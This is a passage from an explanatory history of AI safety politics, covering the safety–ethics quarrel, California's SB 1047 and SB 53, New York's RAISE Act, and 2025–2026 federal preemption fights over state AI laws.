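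Some evidence suggests that concern about safety played a part in Altman's dismissal. He had recently complained about a paper Toner co-wrote, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever testified that after the dismissal the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic and that Toner seemed the most supportive, which she disputes. Two directors were probably more willing to act on what Sutskever told them because they were concerned about safety, but they could not have dismissed Altman without him.

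The crisis hurt the movement anyway. Safety advocates had hoped that a non-profit board could restrain an AI company, and this one had failed within a week. Opponents of regulation could now describe effective altruism as a danger to business.

### The quarrel with AI ethics researchers

Gebru had attacked the safety agenda before the pause letter. Google had pushed her out in 2020 in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the costs and biases of large language models. In a 2022 essay for *Wired*, she argued that EA-linked billionaires had paid for a narrow kind of AI safety, and that companies founded in its name were building the systems they warned about. Open Philanthropy had in fact given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

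When the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, replied that its warnings about powerful digital minds diverted attention from what companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Their complaint is partly about responsibility, because attributing the danger to a future machine with its own goals makes today's executives look like worried experts rather than people who could be held liable for harm.

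Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared longtermist views, objects to the moral theory itself, because giving full weight to 10²⁴ possible future people can make almost any suffering today seem negligible. Gebru and Torres developed this criticism in a 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", their acronym for seven ideologies including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same beliefs motivate both the people racing to build human-level AI and those who fear it. They propose building systems with a defined purpose that engineers can properly test. An old email by Nick Bostrom containing racist remarks, for which he apologised in January 2023, made many of their readers more receptive to the criticism.

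Safety researchers responded with several arguments. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them. Bengio and Hinton had built their careers outside effective altruism, and Hinton had left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. People can also care about an event that would kill everyone alive without accepting longtermism. The acronym groups people who want to slow AI down with people who want to speed it up, although the two sides fight each other over AI bills.

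The last reply seems right, at least about politics. We can't tell from a shared intellectual ancestry who will support a given rule. The objection to the funders is stronger, because a field that depends on one couple with a stake in an AI company has an obvious conflict of interest. That is a reason to check the field's claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. The dispute about responsibility depends partly on what each side asks for. Unlike a vague sentence about extinction, the audits and liability that the Future of Life Institute also wanted would cost a company a good deal of money.

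### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Much of the quarrel depends on the claim that the more people worry about extinction, the less they care about discrimination or disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

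Some participants read news headlines about AI catastrophe, others about AI's present harms, such as bias, and others about its benefits. The researchers then asked them how worried they were about different risks. If the distraction claim were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have been less worried about present harms than the others.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms. In every condition, people worried considerably more about present harms than about extinction. AI ethics researchers therefore had less reason than they thought to fear that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms, and safety groups had persuaded fewer people than the headlines of 2023 suggested.

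The experiments are large and the result is clear, but they test only part of the claim. Reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from months of news coverage. A person can also take on a new worry without giving up another, but Gebru and her colleagues were mostly concerned with Senate committee hearings and foundation money, which are limited.

The laws and declarations of 2023 offer some indirect evidence about whether concern over extinction distracted politicians from present harms. Biden's order had long sections on civil rights, workers and consumers as well as its reporting rule, and the EU's act kept its strict rules on hiring and credit when it added rules for the largest models. Neither text suggests that extinction pushed everything else out. The Bletchley summit fits the critics' account better, because Sunak built it around the most advanced models and invited few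 of the people who study present harms. None of this shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Who publishes with whom

In their 2025 paper *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller describe AI safety and AI ethics researchers as working in silos and measure how separate the two communities are. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

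More than 80% of collaborations were between researchers in the same community. If the two communities were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. About 5% of the papers, or 320, accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed a small number of the best-connected authors from the map, the separation became much sharper. Much of the contact between the communities could therefore be lost if a few people changed jobs or lost their funding.

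Academics in most subjects write mainly with people who work on similar problems, so some separation is normal and need not mean hostility. The result also depends on how the study sorted papers into safety and ethics, which is difficult for subjects such as explaining a model's decisions. Technical conferences leave out much of what both sides produce, including law articles, policy reports and the forum posts on which AI safety relies heavily. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of political cooperation, since groups can support the same policy without writing papers together. The Future of Life Institute and Gebru's group, for example, both pressed the EU to regulate general-purpose models in 2023.

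## California's SB 1047 and later state laws, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A safety group that had received money from Open Philanthropy helped to write the bill. By September labour unions and Hollywood actors were asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it and most of the AI industry was asking for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill.

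### What SB 1047 required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Biden's reporting rule used the same operations threshold, and the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth as many. Because of the cost threshold, a model above 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered once computing became cheap enough to train it for $100 million or less.

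Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for danger. The developer would have to publish the plan but could remove trade secrets and security details. Before release, it would have to assess the model, and it could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

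Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by an AI acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers were not responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

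The bill held developers to a standard of reasonable care, the test used in negligence cases. A court would consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers. Only the attorney general and whistleblowers could sue under the bill. The main fine was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so a model trained with $100 million of computing power could bring a fine of up to $10 million and then up to $30 million. This fine applied only when a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

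The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It protected employees who reported dangers and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

### The amendments

The early version of the bill let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The developer had to certify this before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out the contradiction, and legislators removed the exemption in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explains that legislators also narrowed the shutdown duty, which had alarmed people who build on open models. A developer would have to be able to shut down only the copies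 it controlled, not those that other people had downloaded.

Another problem with open models was much harder to solve. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can fine-tune the model by training it further on new data. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for altered copies unless someone used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune them. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of all those copies. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked figures, which may be unreliable, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee postponed the problem by letting a new state agency adjust the threshold later.

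Wiener made bigger concessions on 15 August. He dropped the proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Companies would have to show reasonable care, an easier standard than the earlier "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* adds that the bill no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model among the orders a court could make. Audits would start two years earlier than in the June text, but a developer would no longer need an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

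Anthropic had asked for amendments in July. After the changes, Dario Amodei told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he did not fully endorse it.

### The supporters

In the California legislature, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that help draft it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, and only one came from the AI safety field.

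The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the charity behind the 2023 statement on extinction. The charity set it up after Wiener and other policymakers asked for help, and by then had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The fund's letter to legislators argued for the bill on grounds of public safety and national security. The charity's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Musk's company xAI and had co-founded a start-up that tests AI models. Critics said the start-up meant he would profit from compulsory audits, and he gave up his stake in it that summer.

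Encode Justice, now called Encode, came from the AI ethics side of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while in high school, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. Encode's backers have included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Encode lobbied for the bill and publicly answered its opponents.

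Economic Security California Action campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. Chris Hughes, who, like Moskovitz, helped to start Facebook, co-founded the group's national parent. In a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's director, Teri Olle, said it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power". Olle could want the bill without believing that AI might cause extinction, since her group could support CalCompute for its own sake.

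In June the alliance behind the bill was still narrow. Many of the 39 supporters registered with the Assembly committee were small technology companies or AI safety groups, including MATS, Redwood Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT. The only union was the California council of the Service Employees International Union. The Latino Community Foundation and the California branch of Indivisible, a progressive network, had also registered their support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it.

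More unions backed the bill over the summer, as did the National Organization for Women, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, and Musk. Hinton and Bengio had supported it from early on. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, asked Newsom to sign it in September, and more than 100 people in film and television signed a letter supporting it. Actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from using AI copies of them without consent. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on that subject at the union's headquarters. The union already had the AI laws its members needed most, so the governor could veto SB 1047 without losing much of the union's goodwill.

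AI ethics researchers were largely absent from the June list. Neither Gebru's institute nor the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, appears on it as a supporter or an opponent.

### The opponents

The 19 groups registered against the bill in June were nearly all trade associations. They included the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply barriers for roadworks, so some of the groups were probably following the Chamber of Commerce more than defending an interest in AI. The Chamber's coalition argued that the state should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and that developers couldn't foresee everything people might do with their models.

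Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to trade groups that were, though a company may not agree with everything its trade group does. OpenAI openly opposed the bill in August 2024, saying that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed it. The Markup (2024) noted that the companies criticized the testing requirements but said little about the whistleblower protections.

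Investors in start-ups campaigned hardest against the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each organized a letter signed by more than 100 start-ups, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the bill would deter investment and weaken America's lead. Both firms also own stakes in OpenAI, so they had a financial interest in a larger company as well.

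Open-model developers had a stronger case because they could not control how others fine-tuned their models. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models and could not monitor what people did with them. A coalition also argued, in a letter published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, that open models had been essential to AI safety research because outsiders can study their inner workings. The bill could have damaged the research its supporters wanted if developers had responded by publishing fewer models.

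Some prominent academics also opposed the bill, including Andrew Ng of Stanford and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist as well as a professor in New York. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote that it would hurt universities and open-source developers. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a company she founded. Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill.

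The split among Democrats probably hurt most. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, issued her own statement against it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill had little evidence behind it, used arbitrary thresholds and dealt with dangers that were a federal responsibility. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode that a Congress in gridlock over AI was trying to stop a state from acting. That was fair, but it didn't answer Lofgren's point about evidence.

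### "EA" and "doomer" as arguments

When someone posted a list of EA-linked groups that supported the bill, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" (Fortune, 2024). Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* claims that "doomers", largely funded by effective altruists, led almost all the early AI policy groups, and that legislators listened to them because nobody else showed up. It calls Hendrycks the intellectual force behind the bill.

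Much of this is accurate, but it is a weak argument against the bill because it does not explain why audits or safety plans would do harm. It also leaves out Encode, Economic Security California Action and the unions, who had other reasons to want the bill.

Supporters mostly responded to the substance of the criticisms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched what the leading companies already claimed to do. Wiener's side pointed out that a start-up unable to spend $100 million on one model had no duties under the bill. Transformer answered the charge that large companies wanted regulation to crush small rivals by saying that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill. The Nation (2024) dismissed the warning that AI companies would leave California, since the bill applied to anyone doing business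 there.

The legislature passed the bill despite the label. The Senate first approved it 32 to 1, and both houses approved the final version at the end of August.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was making critical decisions, using sensitive data or working in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict rules even when it did something basic. The message does not mention effective altruism or extinction.

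The first objection implies a law that covers more models, while the second implies one that exempts harmless uses. Aguirre's reply to critics of computing thresholds, that missing some risks is a poor argument for doing nothing, also applies to the first objection. That month, Newsom also told a technology conference that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. He began his argument in the veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Outsiders can't tell how much the arguments influenced him and how much the lobbying did.

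His second objection is close to AI ethics researchers' longstanding view that rules should begin with how AI affects people in hiring, health care or policing. If well-known ethics groups had endorsed SB 1047, he would have found it harder to present use-based rules as the alternative, though he could still have cited opposition from Li, Pelosi and the companies.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, predicted a backlash in his essay *What Comes After SB 1047?* He feared that safety advocates, having failed with what they saw as a light-touch bill, would join unions and "tech 'ethics' activists" in pushing for much broader rules on how people use AI. He was half right, because the alliance did broaden.

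### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, including Li, to lead a working group on frontier AI. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047. In July he added transparency rules based on the working group's advice. Encode AI (2025) welcomed the expansion as a "trust-but-verify" approach.

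The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have the most duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. They must also follow the framework and summarise the results of their assessments when they release a model. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company could publish a weak framework and fully comply with it.

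Companies won further cuts before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists them: the bill dropped independent audits, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and no longer protected contractors as whistleblowers. Companies would also send risk assessments of models they use only internally to the state in confidence instead of publishing them. The governor's expert working group had stressed the value of independent evaluation, so the legislature gave developers more on audits than the group had advised.

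The supporters' list had meanwhile grown to more than 50 organisations and now included the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and several other children's groups, and TechEquity Action, which works on technology's effects on housing and jobs. The law gave some of these allies a role. Unions, for example, fill three of the 14 seats on the body that plans CalCompute. But the law's main provisions don't cover children, discrimination or jobs, so these groups were backing a modest law on catastrophes and hoping for help with their own bills later.

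The Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, alongside Encode and Economic Security California Action. Nick Beckstead, who had run Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, co-founded the Secure AI Project. The sponsors' tie to effective altruism was therefore as strong as before, though the new sponsor's name was much less familiar.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It had a commercial reason as well as a public one to support the law, which required its rivals to adopt practices it already followed. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies, which had warned in 2024 that regulation would hurt start-ups, still wanted changes. They complained that the revenue test exempted small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a risky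 model.

OpenAI responded more aggressively to Encode, serving the group with a subpoena during the Musk lawsuit for information about its funding and its communications on SB 53. OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics, but Encode said he did not fund it. A small non-profit that joins a dispute over AI regulation can face such legal demands whoever its donors are.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

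### New York's RAISE Act and the audit bills

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it with Alex Bores, an assemblyman whose later run for Congress was opposed with AI industry money. As passed, the bill carried fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

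| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Published, and must show reasonable care | Published; the company sets its own standard | Published; the company sets its own standard |
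| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | Every year | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic both spoke favourably of the rewritten New York law, though they still preferred a single federal standard. OpenAI had softened its position, but the laws had changed much more, in the companies' favour. A $1 million fine is trivial for a developer with revenue in the billions, so these laws depend mainly on publicity and on companies' fear of being caught in a false statement.

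Illinois took up frontier AI in SB 315 in 2026. In California, two other bills addressed audits, which had been dropped from SB 53. SB 813, as Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI systems as safe. Certification would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits. That offers companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but a certifier that competes for their business has a reason to be lenient, and an injured person could lose a claim because of its mistake. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with the state, restricted their conflicts of interest, and given the public a way to report misconduct. Because it applied to audits of AI in general, it was as relevant to a biased hiring tool as to a frontier model, and it came closest of all these bills to serving the safety and ethics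 camps equally.

### The missing welfare funders

Neither GiveWell, the Against Malaria Foundation nor any other large funder of global health appears on the June 2024 list of SB 1047's supporters or the September 2025 list for SB 53. The closest to a welfare group on either list is AI for Animals, which is concerned with how AI will affect animals and supported SB 53. Open Philanthropy, which funded both malaria nets and AI safety, took part only through its grantees.

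Their absence probably made no difference to the result. SB 1047 passed both houses easily without them, and nothing in Newsom's veto message suggests that a letter from them would have changed his mind. GiveWell has no expertise in AI and no members in Sacramento to pressure legislators. Federal tax law also limits how much a charity can lobby, and lobbying on the bill would have risked annoying donors who give to GiveWell because its work is measurable and uncontroversial.

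Nobody from the part of the movement that buys mosquito nets took part, which may have affected the argument about labels. Tan's joke worked because his readers associated "EA" with fear of AI, and nobody was there to challenge that association. But an endorsement from GiveWell would have added another EA-linked name to the list he was mocking. The unions and children's groups that joined later were more useful allies because nobody could plausibly call them doomers.

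## Federal preemption and campaign money, 2025 to 2026

While California and New York were writing their laws on frontier AI, much of the AI industry was asking Washington for preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. The proposal led AI safety groups to ally with unions, children's advocates and Trump supporters who distrust Silicon Valley. Two rival networks of political committees took opposite sides on it, and together they spent more than $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections.

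### The moratorium

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in a blog post in May 2024. A year later House Republicans put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* points out that when Congress overrode state laws in the past, on trucking and food labels for example, it replaced them with national rules, but the moratorium included none.

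The Senate can pass budget measures by a simple majority, so the sponsors needed a link between AI laws and the budget. Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband grants. A state that took any of the new money and kept regulating AI would risk its whole share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. Poor, rural states would have found the offer hardest to refuse. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the programme, but the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and only 0.3% of New York's.

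Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. They also argued, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law*, that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford to comply with every state's rules. These are reasonable arguments for a single national law, but the moratorium would have suspended the state laws without creating one. Dario Amodei made this objection in the *New York Times*, where he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

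State officials feared losing laws they had already passed. Forty attorneys general from both parties warned that the moratorium would cancel protections against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams. Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove it from the bill, although they supported the rest. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and former school counsellor, told Woolf that her state had just passed a law to protect children from AI. The moratorium would have undone it, and the legislature would not meet again for two years.

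Union leaders also opposed the moratorium because states had begun to regulate how employers use AI. Some Republican senators shared their worry about jobs, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

Populist conservatives were more afraid of the companies than of the technology. Many had resented social media companies since the pandemic for removing conservative posts. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reported that Mike Davis, a conservative activist, attacked the moratorium on Steve Bannon's show as an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She then said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator*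 films.

The moratorium threatened state laws that AI safety groups had spent two years working for. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act just weeks earlier. The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the moratorium. Its head of government affairs, Jason Van Beek, had been a Senate aide for many years and had worked on the 2004 campaign of John Thune, by then the Republican majority leader. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, also opposed the moratorium.

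The opponents seem to have coordinated within their own circles more than with one another. Demand Progress, a technology policy group, brought together more than 140 civil society organisations. The governors and attorneys general wrote their own letters. Davis and Bannon tried to persuade conservative voters and senators, and Davis texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. No public evidence shows that one organisation directed these efforts, and the groups did not need one because they all wanted senators to delete the same paragraph.

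Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who was concerned about children and copyright, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium. She abandoned it after Bannon and others complained to her office. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium.

The opposition was much smaller than that margin suggests. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites Neil Chilson, one of the moratorium's main defenders, as saying that once Republican leaders knew they had lost, they arranged a nearly unanimous vote to reunite the party and hide the real count. The opponents had needed only about four Republicans. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about extinction, also notes that hardly anyone mentioned extinction during the fight. He concludes that people can oppose a bad bill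 for different reasons, but supporters of a good one have to agree on its purpose.

### A call to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement meant to unite left and right. It called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, did not sign.

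The conservatives can want the same ban as longtermists for religious reasons, without relying on an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, told Woolf that many evangelicals object to AI because they believe God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, called the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors".

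Others who distrust the AI industry don't believe that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The investor Roger McNamee, a critic of the technology companies, told Woolf that a statistical process applied to stored data could do so only by causing mass unemployment and then a revolution. He could join a campaign against the moratorium but would have little reason to support a ban on superintelligence.

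The statement is therefore weak evidence of a lasting alliance. It showed that well-known people from both sides would support a much more radical demand than the audits and safety plans in SB 1047. But they risked little by signing. The statement left open who would enforce the ban, how a government would recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it, and who would judge whether scientists agreed. Congress did not pass such a ban.

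### OpenAI's subpoenas

Also in October 2025, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote publicly about the subpoena his group had received from OpenAI. He said that a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. At least six other non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, among them the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a very small watchdog group. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI wanted records of everyone his group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

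Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the brief raised a fair question about who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk, and that subpoenas were a normal way to find out. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

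Kwon's explanation is plausible for questions about money, particularly for the Future of Life Institute, whose first grants Musk had paid for. It is much less plausible for messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

### The December order

Supporters of the moratorium tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in November 2025, according to UnHerd (2025), and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and the withholding of federal funds. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous"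 state laws and deny the states that had them part of their broadband funding. About $21 billion was at risk, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026).

The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but exempt those on child safety, data centres and state procurement. Children's advocates had helped to defeat the moratorium, so the exemption for child safety could have drawn them away from the alliance. Laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, had no exemption.

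A dispute in Utah tested how far the exemption went. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026). Fiefia withdrew the bill but plans to reintroduce it.

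Colorado also retreated. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and in May the state replaced it before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

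Most states seem to have ignored the threat. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the year before, and that the Illinois bill requiring frontier developers to hire auditors had passed almost unanimously. The order set back AI regulation in a few states where the government was already divided or controlled by Republicans.

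### A federal law in exchange for preemption

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal rules in return for preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it covered companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish a safety plan and, every six months, give independent auditors full access to their records, staff and systems. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

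In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, but they could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. Both the audits and the freeze on state regulation would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models but has never had a basis in law.

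On catastrophic risk, the draft was much stronger than SB 53, which requires no audit and caps fines at $1 million. Under the draft, a company that ignored one duty for two weeks could owe $14 million. Someone who cared only about catastrophes might well have accepted the deal. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, liked the draft, and four more members of Congress, two from each party, supported it.

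Unions opposed the House draft because federal audits of frontier models would do little for warehouse workers managed by algorithms. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said she would applaud a serious attempt to regulate dangerous AI but that restricting states was "not acceptable", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

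Fiefia's position was closer to a compromise. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and reports that he would not accept a three-year freeze. But he thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

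It is more surprising that AI safety groups refused the draft, since it offered them the audits that California had twice failed to enact. ARI's Carson called the loss of state power "a generational mistake". Another safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Besides solidarity with the unions, the groups had reason to refuse because the audits could disappear after three years and states were passing stronger laws every year.

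Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan announced that the bill would instead set a "floor", so states could keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text of the new version had not yet come out.

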